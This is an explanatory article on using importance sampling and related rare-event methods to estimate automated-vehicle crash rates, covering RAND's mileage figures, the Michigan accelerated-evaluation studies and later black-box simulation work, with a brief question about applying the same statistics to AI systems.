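# Importance sampling in automated-vehicle testing, and whether it carries over to AI agents

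## Why rare failures take billions of test miles to measure

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a rare event. The tester makes the event happen more often than it would in reality, counts how often it occurs, and weights each test case to correct the count. Since 2016 researchers have used the method to estimate the crash rates of automated vehicles, in which software steers, brakes and accelerates for some or all of a journey. They adopted it because serious crashes are so rare per mile that ordinary test driving gives almost no information about them.

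Kalra and Paddock quantified the difficulty in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, using human drivers as the benchmark. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, which comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 without a death. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.014, so even a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would most likely have had none.

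How many miles would be enough depends on what one wants to show. Kalra and Paddock worked through three questions, each for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes:

| Miles needed to show... | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| with no failures at all, that the rate is at most the human one (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
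| what the rate is, to within 20%, if it is close to the human one (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are a lower bound because they assume no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement. Measuring the death rate without that assumption takes 8.8 billion miles. Testing whether the vehicles are safer than people, which is presumably what the public wants to know, takes 11 billion miles at "80% power", meaning that the test would detect a real 20% improvement four times out of five. The study also gives a figure of 5 billion miles for this test, but with that many miles it would detect the improvement only half the time. If the vehicles were 5% better than human drivers instead of 20%, the requirement would rise to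 215 billion miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year. It would need 12.5 years to cover the first of the three distances for deaths, 400 for the second and about 500 for the third. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars would finish the first in six weeks. But putting 10,000 cars on the road is a deployment, and the evidence was supposed to come first. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026 (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026), but its service was already open to the public by then.

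These mileage requirements are, if anything, too low. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as a known constant, though it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and could keep falling. Their calculation also assumes that the vehicle has the same chance of failing in every mile. Xingyu Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that a software update can break this assumption. When that happens, miles driven with the old software are weaker evidence about the new version.

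### What a clean record proves

The figure of 275 million comes from a calculation short enough to do by hand. Suppose a vehicle has probability $p$ of a fatal failure in any one mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of $n$ clean miles in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The tester wants $n$ so large that a vehicle with failure rate $p$ would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

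$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. Substituting $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ gives about 275 million miles.

The same relation also gives the rule of three, under which the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure probability is $3/n$ after $n$ trials with no failure. Medical researchers have used it for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, credits the formula to Hanley, and gives it for $n$ above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 3% with 95% confidence. The true rate may be just under 3% or a thousand times smaller, and the surgeon can't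 tell which from that record.

### Scenarios and how often they occur

Most miles contain nothing that could go wrong, so the mile is an inefficient unit of testing. Researchers therefore often work with *scenarios*, which are short stretches of events that the vehicle must handle and that a few numbers can describe. In a cut-in, for example, another car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated vehicle, and the numbers are the other car's speed, the gap between the two cars, and the time until they would collide if neither changed speed. We call this list of numbers $x$. Test engineers call a scenario "logical" when they have fixed only the ranges (gaps from 5 to 75 metres, say) and "concrete" when every number has a value and a simulator can run it.

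The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the maker intends the vehicle to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016 and gives restrictions on geography, environment and time of day as examples. A robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of one city, in daylight and dry weather. Cut-ins happen on those streets, so they belong to the domain, but the domain doesn't specify whether the car will meet one every ten miles or every thousand.

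An *operational profile* fills that gap. The term comes from software engineering, where it means a probability distribution over the inputs that a program will meet in use, and Xingyu Zhao and colleagues describe the operational design domain as an operational profile without its distribution. For the same robotaxi the profile might put one cut-in in every 30 miles, and a gap under 5 metres in one cut-in out of 5,000. (These numbers are invented. Getting real ones takes a great deal of recorded driving.)

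When used in a calculation, these frequencies are called the *base distribution*, which vehicle researchers write as a probability density $f(x)$. It can cover everything the vehicle encounters or just one kind of scenario. For cut-ins, $f$ is high for long gaps that close slowly and almost zero for three-metre gaps that close fast. Most crashes come from short gaps that close fast.

A *failure indicator*, $I(x)$, marks a test run 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. In a simulated cut-in, it might be 1 if the outlines of the two cars overlap at any moment. Testers can also count near misses, or moments when a human driver takes over, but the choice changes what the result means and how much testing it requires. In RAND's table, measuring the crash rate to within 20% takes 51 million miles, and measuring the death rate to the same precision takes more than 170 times as many.

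With these pieces the quantity of interest is

$$p = \int I(x)\, f(x)\, dx,$$

the probability that a scenario drawn from real driving ends in failure. For cut-ins, multiplying $p$ by the number of cut-ins per mile gives the rate of cut-in crashes per mile. The base distribution $f$ sits inside the integral, so a different $f$ gives a different $p$ for exactly the same car.

### The crude Monte Carlo sample size

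The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to draw $n$ scenarios from the base distribution, run each one and take the fraction that fail. Statisticians call this *crude Monte Carlo*. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Ding Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) explains why this method is slow.

Each run is in effect a toss of a very biased coin, with variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent runs has variance $p(1-p)/n$, so the confidence interval around the estimate extends on either side by

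$$z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. That width means little by itself. An error of one in a million is excellent if the true probability is one in ten and useless if it is one in a hundred million. What matters is the width relative to $p$. Dividing by $p$ and requiring the result to be no larger than some tolerance $\beta$ gives

$$z\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}} \le \beta, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad n \ge \frac{z^2}{\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

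If each mile is one trial, with $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and a tolerance of 20%, then $z^2/\beta^2 = (1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ and $(1-p)/p$ is about 91.7 million. Their product is 8.8 billion miles, the same as RAND's figure for measuring the death rate.

For small $p$, the tester should expect to see 96 failures by the end of the test, regardless of the value of $p$. Precision depends on the number of failures observed, and $p$ only determines how long it takes to observe them. Tightening the tolerance from 20% to 10% raises the expected number to 384. Safety becomes harder to confirm as the vehicle improves, because making it ten times safer leaves the number at 96 for the 20% tolerance but makes the wait ten times longer.

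Simulation removes the danger and much of the cost of testing, but it doesn't reduce $n$ if scenarios are still drawn from the base distribution, because nearly all of them are harmless traffic. To get 96 failures from fewer runs, a tester has to draw scenarios from a distribution in which failures are common, then use importance weights to correct for the change in distribution.

### Why test tracks and worst-case search give no rate

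Carmakers already had quicker ways to test a car. Consumer safety programmes such as the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) and its European and Chinese counterparts run cars through a fixed set of situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these programmes as checks on whether a safety feature works in predefined scenarios, and argues that a crash rate needs a separate estimate. Fixed tests are repeatable, but Ding Zhao and colleagues warn that a carmaker can tune a car to them. It is also not fully known how the chosen situations correspond to conditions on the road.

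Even an honest result on a well-chosen track test leaves out the number that matters most. Say a car crashes in one of every ten runs of a very tight cut-in. If drivers on real roads cut in that tightly once every 1,000 miles, the weakness causes a crash every 10,000 miles, and the car is a menace. If they do it once in a million miles, it causes one crash every 10 million miles. The track result is the same in both cases. In symbols, if $p_i$ is the failure probability in scenarios of type $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of real driving scenarios that belong to that type, the overall failure probability is

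$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i.$$

Track tests can supply some of the $p_i$, provided that the runs within each type follow the natural mix of gaps and speeds, but no number of track tests can supply the $w_i$. A tester may therefore cover every cell of a test matrix and still have no estimate of the remaining risk.

Worst-case search uses an optimisation algorithm to look for the scenario that the vehicle handles worst. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it ignores how probable the scenario is, and Ding Zhao and colleagues add that it may be an unfair way to compare two designs. A car that fails only in a very rare combination of events can look worse than one that fails slightly less badly every week. Software engineers met this problem long ago. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues recall an IBM study in which more than 60% of the faults in large systems were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would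 appear on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing all of them would have done little for users.

Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes occurred with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. This does not show that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile than bad ones, because they also account for most driving. But if that share is typical, an estimate built only from extreme cases would leave out most crashes.

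Directed testing can still be a good way to *improve* a car, but whether it works better than random driving depends on how often each scenario occurs. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues compare the two in a simple model, in which a single fault affects one type of scenario and the directed tester divides the effort evenly among $n$ types. Directed testing produces the safer car if the affected type makes up much less than $1/n$ of real driving, because random driving would seldom reach it. Random driving does better if the type makes up much more than $1/n$.

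A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and to keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment. The vehicles must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Showing that for fatal crashes by mileage alone would mean driving the distances in RAND's table.

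The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that answer a billion or more requests a day. If a system harmlessly answers a million test requests drawn at random from real use, the rule of three still allows for up to three harmful answers per million, or 3,000 a day at a billion requests. Importance sampling has shortened testing for vehicles, but whether it can do so for AI depends on whether anyone can supply a base distribution and a failure indicator for a language model, which generates text, or for an AI agent, which takes many actions in a row.

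## The first accelerated tests of automated vehicles, 2016–2017

Researchers at the University of Michigan had a fast test for automated vehicles before they knew how to convert its result into a crash rate. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2016), describes the early version, which simulated one car following another. The lead car's acceleration and braking came from a statistical model of human driving, based on recorded trips. Zhao removed the most common 99.5% of that behaviour, which left mostly hard braking and hard acceleration. When a simulated human driver followed this lead car, the two collided once every 6.98 miles. On American roads, police record one rear-end crash per 817,000 miles, and about half of all crashes go unreported, so the test seemed to run roughly 58,500 times faster than real driving.

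But that factor came from human drivers, and there is no reason for it to hold for a machine. A car that brakes very well in emergencies but otherwise follows too closely would have a quite different factor. Zhao concluded that the method could rank two vehicles but might get the actual crash rate of either wrong. The method lacked a record of how much more often each dangerous event occurred in the test than on the road.

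Importance sampling keeps that record. Researchers had already used it to study rare events in telecommunication networks, finance and insurance. Ding Zhao and colleagues applied it to vehicles in their lane-change study, which they believed was the first such use.

### A cut-in as three numbers

The base distribution came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a project that recorded ordinary driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Ninety-eight of its cars carried a sensor that measured the distance to the vehicle ahead and the position of the lane markings. Over about 1.3 million miles, these cars recorded 403,581 lane changes in which another vehicle moved in ahead of them. Zhao and colleagues kept only the roughly 174,000 in which the other vehicle was slower, which occurred once every 7.64 miles.

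Three numbers describe the lane change at the moment the other car's centre line crosses the lane marking: that car's speed, the gap (the "range", $R$) and the time to collision (TTC). The other car then holds its speed for the rest of the simulation, and the automated vehicle's starting speed follows from the three numbers.

For the range and the time to collision the study used the inverses, $1/R$ and $1/\text{TTC}$. A gap of 50 metres becomes 0.02 and a gap of 5 metres becomes 0.2, so danger now means a large value, and the dangerous cases sit in the tail of the distribution, where standard curves can describe them. The fits were as follows:

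- For speed, the study kept the recorded histogram, which has one hump for local roads and another for highways.
- Inverse range followed a Pareto distribution, a curve with a tail that falls off slowly. Software picked it from 17 candidate families.
- Inverse time to collision followed an exponential distribution, with a mean that falls as speed rises. A Pareto curve fitted almost equally well, and the researchers took the exponential for simplicity.

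Range had little effect on time to collision at a given speed, so the researchers treated the two as independent and multiplied the three densities to get $f(x)$. Nearly all the recorded cut-ins were harmless, so the part of $f$ that matters for crashes is an extrapolation from the fitted curves. A later section discusses what happens when the extrapolation is wrong.

The "automated vehicle" had only adaptive cruise control, designed to keep it two seconds behind the car ahead, and automatic emergency braking, which takes over when the time to collision drops below a threshold. The braking model came from published tests of a 2011 Volvo V60, and Zhao and colleagues caution that it may not represent the production system well. The simulated road was flat and had good grip. In the thesis, Zhao lists fog, low light, pedestrians' hand gestures and slippery surfaces as things that could make an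 automated vehicle fail, but explains that the work covers only the behaviour of surrounding drivers.

The study counted three kinds of failure. A *conflict* occurs when the automated vehicle comes within 30 feet of the other car's rear bumper, and a *crash* when the gap reaches zero. For *injuries*, the study replaced the failure indicator's 0 or 1 with each crash's probability of moderate-to-fatal injury, calculated from impact speed.

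### Importance weights

The tester draws scenarios from a *proposal distribution* $q(x)$, in which short gaps and fast closing are common, and records for each one the *importance weight*

$$w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A scenario that occurs a thousand times more often in the test than on the road has a weight of 0.001. The estimate of the failure probability is the average of the weighted failures:

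$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad x_i \text{ drawn from } q.$$

In the invented profile, one cut-in out of 5,000 has a gap under 5 metres. If the proposal raises that share to one in two, each of these tight cut-ins has a weight of $0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004$. If the car crashes in 100 of 1,000 test runs, and all 100 crashes involve tight cut-ins, the estimate is $100 \times 0.0004/1{,}000$, or one crash per 25,000 cut-ins. A direct calculation gives the same rate, because about 500 of the runs were tight and the car crashed in a fifth of them, and a fifth of one in 5,000 is one in 25,000.

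The general proof takes one line. Multiply and divide the integral for $p$ by $q(x)$:

$$p = \int I(x)\,f(x)\,dx = \int I(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = E_q\big[I(x)\,w(x)\big].$$

The last expression is the expected value of a single weighted run when scenarios come from $q$. Every term in the average therefore has expected value $p$, and so does the average, which means the estimate is *unbiased*. The proof requires only that $q$ give some probability to every failure that can occur under $f$.

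That condition is easy to satisfy and offers little protection. Suppose a proposal gives one kind of failure a probability of one in a billion. A test of 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no such failure, and its estimate will be too low. If a test does contain one, the failure's weight will be enormous and the estimate will be far too high. "Unbiased" means only that these errors average out over infinitely many tests, and a tester runs just one. This problem is called *under-coverage*.

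A good proposal is one that makes the weighted failures vary little. The same steps that gave the crude Monte Carlo sample size now give

$$n \ge \frac{z^2}{\beta^2}\left(\frac{E_q\big[I(x)\,w(x)^2\big]}{p^2} - 1\right),$$

and setting $q = f$, so that every weight is 1, brings back the crude formula. The bracket shrinks to zero for one particular proposal, the base distribution restricted to failures:

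$$q^*(x) = \frac{I(x)\,f(x)}{p}.$$

Every scenario drawn from $q^*$ is a failure and every weight equals $p$ exactly, so a single run gives the right answer with no variance. But the formula for $q^*$ contains $p$, so writing it down requires already knowing the failure probability and exactly which scenarios fail. $q^*$ is therefore useful only as a target for practical proposal distributions to approach.

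### A worked example with one variable

Suppose one number, the hazard, describes each scenario. It follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the car fails whenever the hazard exceeds 14. The failure probability $p$ is then $e^{-14}$, or about $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$. The lane-change study aimed for an error of at most 20% with 80% confidence, for which $z$ is 1.28 and $z^2/\beta^2$ is about 41. Crude Monte Carlo would need about $41/p$ runs, or 49 million.

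Now draw the hazard from an exponential distribution with mean $m$ instead. The weight is $w(x) = m\,e^{-x(1-1/m)}$, and working out the integral in the sample-size formula gives

$$n \approx 41\left(\frac{m^2}{2m-1}\,e^{14/m} - 1\right).$$

| Mean of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.00008% | 49 million |
| 2 | 0.09% | 60,000 |
| 5 | 6% | 1,830 |
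| 14 | 37% | 770 |
| 100 | 87% | 2,330 |

With a mean of 14, the test takes 770 runs, while crude Monte Carlo takes 49 million, about 64,000 times as many. Raising the mean further makes the test less efficient. At a mean of 100, most runs fail, but many of the failures have hazards of 50 or 100, which almost never occur under $f$. Their weights are practically zero, so they add almost nothing to the estimate.

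The example also shows why the method looked promising for very safe cars. If the failure threshold moves out until failure is a thousand times rarer, crude Monte Carlo needs 49 billion runs, while importance sampling with a proposal distribution centred on the new threshold needs about 1,150.

A proposal suited to one question can be inefficient for another. If the tester keeps the mean of 14 but wants to know how often the hazard exceeds 1, which happens 37% of the time, the skewed test needs about 280 runs and crude Monte Carlo only 71. Zhao found a much worse case in the lane-change simulations. With a proposal tuned by hand for crashes, the estimated conflict rate had not converged after 100,000 runs, while crude Monte Carlo converged after 5,900. The hand-tuned proposal produced more conflicts, but many had weights far below the true conflict rate, so the average depended on a minority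 of the runs.

### Searching for a good proposal

To avoid hand-tuning for every new question, Zhao and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*, an iterative search introduced by the mathematician Reuven Rubinstein. The tester chooses a family of distributions $q_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal $q^*$. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

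$$\int q^*(x)\,\log\frac{q^*(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\,dx.$$

Only $q_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising $\int q^*(x)\log q_\theta(x)\,dx$. Substituting the formula for $q^*$ puts $1/p$ in front of the integral as a constant, and a constant doesn't affect where the maximum lies. The unknown $p$ therefore drops out, which is what makes the search possible. What remains is an average over failures, and the tester can estimate it from runs already made, with the usual weights:

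$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i w(x_i)\,I(x_i)\,\log q_\theta(x_i).$$

In practice, the tester runs a batch of scenarios, fits the family to the weighted failures, and draws the next batch from the fitted distribution. The fit is simple for an exponential family because the new mean is the weighted average of the failed cases. In the worked example, the average hazard among failures is 15, because an exponential variable that passes 14 exceeds it by 1 on average. A proposal with mean 15 requires the same 770 runs as one with mean 14, to within one run.

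For conflicts, the study simulated 100 cut-ins per round and took the parameters from the tenth round. The search had raised the mean inverse range by about 0.12 per metre and barely changed the time to collision. This increase is close to what the exponential example would suggest, since the best proposal there raises the mean by the failure threshold, and the inverse of 30 feet is 0.11 per metre. For crashes, with 500 cut-ins per round, the search shifted the time to collision and did not change the range, which makes sense because time to collision triggers the car's emergency brake.

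The search also beat hand-tuning. For crashes it cut the number of runs from 114,000 to 57,700, and for injuries from 74,100 to 36,300.

The search is weak at the start, however, because each round needs at least one failure to learn from. The crash results imply a crash probability of about seven in a million per cut-in, so if the first round drew 500 cut-ins from the base distribution, only about one in 300 such rounds would contain a crash. Someone therefore has to skew the initial proposal toward crashes before the search begins. This is easy for cut-ins, because short gaps and fast closing are obviously dangerous.

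The choice of distribution family also matters. For inverse range, the proposal was exponential but the base distribution was a Pareto curve, which has a heavier tail, so the weights grow towards the shortest gaps. A cut-off at 0.1 metres keeps them finite. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016) soon replaced the single fitted curves with mixtures of several pieces in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*.

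### What the lane-change study found

For each kind of failure, the researchers ran the simulation twice, once with cut-ins drawn from the base distribution and once from the proposal. They stopped each time when the estimate reached the target of 20% at 80% confidence. The mileages below come from the study, and the numbers of runs for crashes and injuries come from the thesis.

| | Conflict | Crash | Injury |
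|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from the base distribution | 5,900 | 6.13 million | 6.12 million |
| Runs from the proposal | 364 | 57,700 | 36,300 |
| Ratio of runs | 16 | 106 | 169 |
| Equivalent miles of ordinary driving | 45,300 | 47.1 million | 47.0 million |
| Miles driven in the accelerated test | 16.4 | 4,020 | 2,530 |
| Ratio of miles (the reported acceleration factor) | 2,770 | 11,700 | 18,600 |

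In all three cases the two estimates converged to the same value, which confirms that the weights undo the skew, at least inside the simulator. Both estimates used the same fitted $f$ and the same simulated car, so comparing them can't detect an error in either. The check was also possible only because the failures were common enough for crude Monte Carlo to produce an estimate. For crashes, the method reduced the driving needed from about 47 million miles to about 4,000. The billions of miles in RAND's table are for deaths, which the study did not try to estimate.

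The precision target is 80% confidence, looser than RAND's 95%. At 80%, a crude test would produce 41 failures on average instead of 96. Zhao chose 80% because the estimate improved only slowly beyond it while the number of runs kept climbing, and noted that a tester with a bigger budget could choose a higher level. At 95%, the crude and accelerated tests would both take about 2.3 times as long, so the acceleration factor would stay the same.

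Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger acceleration factors for crashes and injuries to the rarity of these events. That fits the difference between conflicts and crashes, but it can't explain the difference between crashes and injuries, because crude Monte Carlo needed almost the same number of runs for both. Every simulated crash adds its probability of injury to the total, so crude Monte Carlo doesn't need to sample any event rarer than a crash. The injury factor is higher because the accelerated estimate converged in fewer runs for injuries than for crashes.

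The crash result is modest compared with the worked example. The simulated crash needed 57,700 runs, while the toy failure needed only 770 despite being about eight times rarer. Real failures depend on several variables at once, so a proposal distribution that adjusts each variable separately covers them only roughly.

### Two sources of speed

The headline factors in miles combine two savings, as the study itself acknowledges, and only one of them comes from importance sampling.

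For conflicts, importance sampling cut the number of runs from 5,900 to 364, a factor of about 16. The rest of the factor of 2,770 comes from skipping uneventful driving. The ordinary test counts each cut-in as 7.64 miles, the average distance a car travels to meet one. The accelerated test counts only the distance covered during the cut-in, which averages about 73 metres. That alone makes the test about 170 times shorter, and 16 times 170 is roughly the reported 2,770. For crashes, importance sampling contributes a factor of about 106 and skipping uneventful driving a factor of about 110.

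Skipping the driving between cut-ins needs no weights, because the tester only has to know how often cut-ins occur. A simulator that runs one cut-in after another, all drawn from the base distribution, gets the full benefit of skipping. The method should therefore be compared with road driving by the factor in miles, and with ordinary simulation by the factor in runs.

Even the factor of 16 somewhat overstates the saving, because the figure of 364 leaves out the 1,000 runs used to find the proposal (ten rounds of 100 cut-ins). With those included, the conflict estimate took at least 1,364 runs, and the saving over crude Monte Carlo falls to a factor of about four. The search matters much less for crashes, since rounds of 500 are small compared with 57,700.

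### Following a car that keeps changing speed

In the cut-in simulations chance enters once, when the three numbers are drawn, and the rest follows mechanically. A driver following another car meets something new all the time, because the lead driver can brake or accelerate at any moment. Zhao's thesis treats this case too, with 163,332 recorded episodes of car-following from the same project. Its model sets the lead car's next acceleration from its current acceleration $a_k$ and speed $v_k$ plus a random disturbance:

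$$a_{k+1} = h_0 + h_1 a_k + h_2 v_k + u_k,$$

where $u_k$ follows a normal distribution and the constants $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ come from the recordings. A run lasts up to 119 time steps. The scenario is now a whole *trajectory*, meaning the full sequence of traffic states, and its importance weight is the probability density of the entire sequence under the base distribution divided by its density under the proposal.

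Zhao first tried the obvious proposal, drawing each acceleration from a wide uniform distribution to make harsh values common, but a million runs produced no usable crash rate. The lead car sped up and braked at random, so the changes in speed mostly cancelled out, and nearly all the crashes that did occur had very small weights.

The method that worked looks for the most probable way to crash. Zhao fixed a time for the collision and asked which sequence of disturbances would bring the gap to zero at that time while being as likely as possible under the base distribution. With normal disturbances of mean $\mu$, this means finding the smallest sum of squares,

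$$\min_{u}\ \sum_k (u_k - \mu)^2 \quad \text{subject to a gap of zero at the chosen time},$$

along with limits on speed and braking. A standard optimisation routine solves the problem before testing starts. The proposal then adds the resulting push to the mean of each disturbance and leaves the random variation in place, so that runs scatter around the likeliest route to a crash. Since a crash can happen at any time, each run draws its target time at random, and the denominator of the weight averages over all the possible targets.

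| Car-following | Conflict | Crash | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from the base distribution | 1.07 million | 430 million | 420 million |
| Runs from the proposal | 3,260 | 3,840 | 3,100 |
| Ratio of runs | 328 | 112,000 | 135,000 |

The widely repeated claim that accelerated evaluation is 300 to 100,000 times faster comes from the car-following test. These factors are ratios of the number of runs, so they should be compared with the lane-change study's 16, 106 and 169, not with its factors in miles. The car-following test's factors are much larger, and the worked example suggests this is because its crashes were about 70 times rarer. Rarer crashes greatly increase the number of runs that crude Monte Carlo needs, but have little effect on the number needed with a well-chosen proposal distribution.

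Zhao could target crashes well because he knew the equations of the vehicle under test, including the settings of its cruise controller, and included them in the optimisation. These equations are linear, so the optimisation can compute the most likely route to a crash exactly. A tester has no comparable equations for a company's driving software. The results also depended heavily on the model of the lead driver, and the crash rate changed exponentially as Zhao varied the size of the random disturbances.

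The search found a manoeuvre that the European NCAP tests of the time did not include. The lead car pulls away, the automated vehicle speeds up to close the gap, and the lead car brakes hard just as the automated vehicle overshoots. Zhao suggested that regulators might consider such cases for certification.

### From simulation to the test track

*From the Lab to the Street* (Zhao and Peng, 2017), a white paper from Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for automated-vehicle research, presented the method to a wider audience. It equated 1,000 test miles with 300,000 to 100 million miles of real-world driving. The range is the same as in the car-following results, which compare simulated episodes of following one car. The equivalence therefore holds for miles spent behind another vehicle and does not cover junctions, pedestrians or other parts of a real journey. In the accompanying announcement,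 *Advancing road-readiness testing of self-driving cars* (2017), the university said that the researchers had evaluated two situations, car-following and merging, and that more work was needed on others.

The same centre later moved the method towards physical testing. Peng (2020), in *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, made accelerated evaluation one of three parts of a closed-track test that an automated vehicle would take before going onto public roads. On a track, the number of runs matters more than the number of miles. The lane-change study's 4,020 miles for crashes consist of 57,700 separate cut-ins. Staging them on a track at one a minute, day and night, would take 40 days.

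## Finding dangerous scenarios nobody has mapped, 2017–2022

A tester without equations like those in Zhao's car-following test can run driving software through a simulated scenario and see whether the car crashes, but can't work out in advance which scenarios will cause a crash. Engineers call such software a *black box*. It may also fail in several unrelated ways. For example, a car might brake too late in tight cut-ins and also fail to recognise a trailer parked across its lane. A proposal distribution with a single peak can cover one of these failures and miss the other. Between 2017 and 2022 researchers became fairly good at finding dangerous scenarios for black boxes, but it was much harder to know whether they had found all the ones that matter.

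### Piecewise mixtures

The first improvement was to the fitted curves. A single curve fitted to mostly harmless cut-ins can be badly wrong in the tail, where the crashes are. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, cut the range of each variable into pieces and fitted each piece separately:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \pi_i\, f_i(x),$$

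where $f_i$ covers only piece $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the share of recorded cut-ins that fall in it. For inverse time to collision, two normal curves described everyday driving and an exponential curve described the tail. The proposal distribution can then change both the shape of each piece and its share of the test.

The cross-entropy search needed two additions. The first let it start without a hand-skewed proposal. Huang and colleagues initially counted a run as a failure if the gap or the time to collision fell below a generous threshold, then tightened the threshold each round until only crashes counted. The second gave every piece a minimum share, for example 1%. Without this minimum, a piece that produces no failures in one batch gets a share of zero. Later batches then never draw from it, so the estimate permanently omits any failures it contains.

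The crash estimate took an average of 7,840 runs with piecewise proposals, compared with 12,320 with single curves and a calculated 55 million with crude Monte Carlo. The paper reports a 7,000-fold speed-up over crude Monte Carlo, but including the 24,000 runs used in the search reduces it to about 1,700-fold. The estimated crash probability was 7.4 in ten million cut-ins, about a ninth of what the 2016 lane-change results imply, even though both studies used the same recordings. The refitted tail may explain some of the gap, and the simulated cars may also have differed.

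### A complete driving system in simulated traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested driving software as a whole, including the networks that interpret sensor data. Their simulator reproduced about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, and placed the car under test among five others. They tested one driving system that relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and another that also used rendered camera images.

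To build the base distribution, O'Kelly and colleagues learned the other drivers' behaviour from data and chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds themselves. The data were videos of traffic on that stretch of road, published by the US Department of Transportation. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate the drivers using generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network produces driving actions and a second is trained to distinguish them from recorded ones. They trained several imitators and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the network's last layer, so that they could draw a new style of driving for each simulation. The videos show only how people drive among other people, not how they behave around an automated vehicle.

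A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision ever fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds. The lowest time to collision in each run also served as a *surrogate*, a graded score that guides the search before it has produced any failures. After each batch, the search refitted the proposal to the worst 1% of runs, whether or not they counted as dangerous. The resulting proposal boxed in the car under test and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which is closer to its sides than to its bumpers.

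The proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events per run as the base distribution. The paper also gives a speed-up of 10 to $300P$ over real-world driving, where $P$ is the number of processors. Most of that speed-up comes from computing, because each processor can simulate up to 30 times faster than real time. Crude Monte Carlo on the same machines would benefit just as much from the faster computing. For the lidar system, the search took 500,000 runs and the estimate another 100,000.

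A factor of 20 is small next to the car-following test's 112,000. One reason is that O'Kelly and colleagues kept the proposal close to the base distribution, allowing the mean of each of the 404 network parameters to move by at most 0.01. The limit kept the simulated drivers reasonably humanlike and the importance weights usable. The effects of small shifts in hundreds of variables multiply, which can make a few weights enormous and the rest almost zero.

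The approach doesn't require knowing how the software works, so researchers could apply it to a commercial product. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used it to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI. They describe this as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system.

### Multilevel splitting

The main alternative to importance sampling is *multilevel splitting*, also called subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. It too needs a graded score. If $g(x)$ is a danger score and a failure means $g(x) > \gamma$, the tester sets intermediate levels $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < \dots < \gamma_K = \gamma$ and uses the identity

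$$\Pr(g > \gamma) = \Pr(g > \gamma_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(g > \gamma_k \mid g > \gamma_{k-1}).$$

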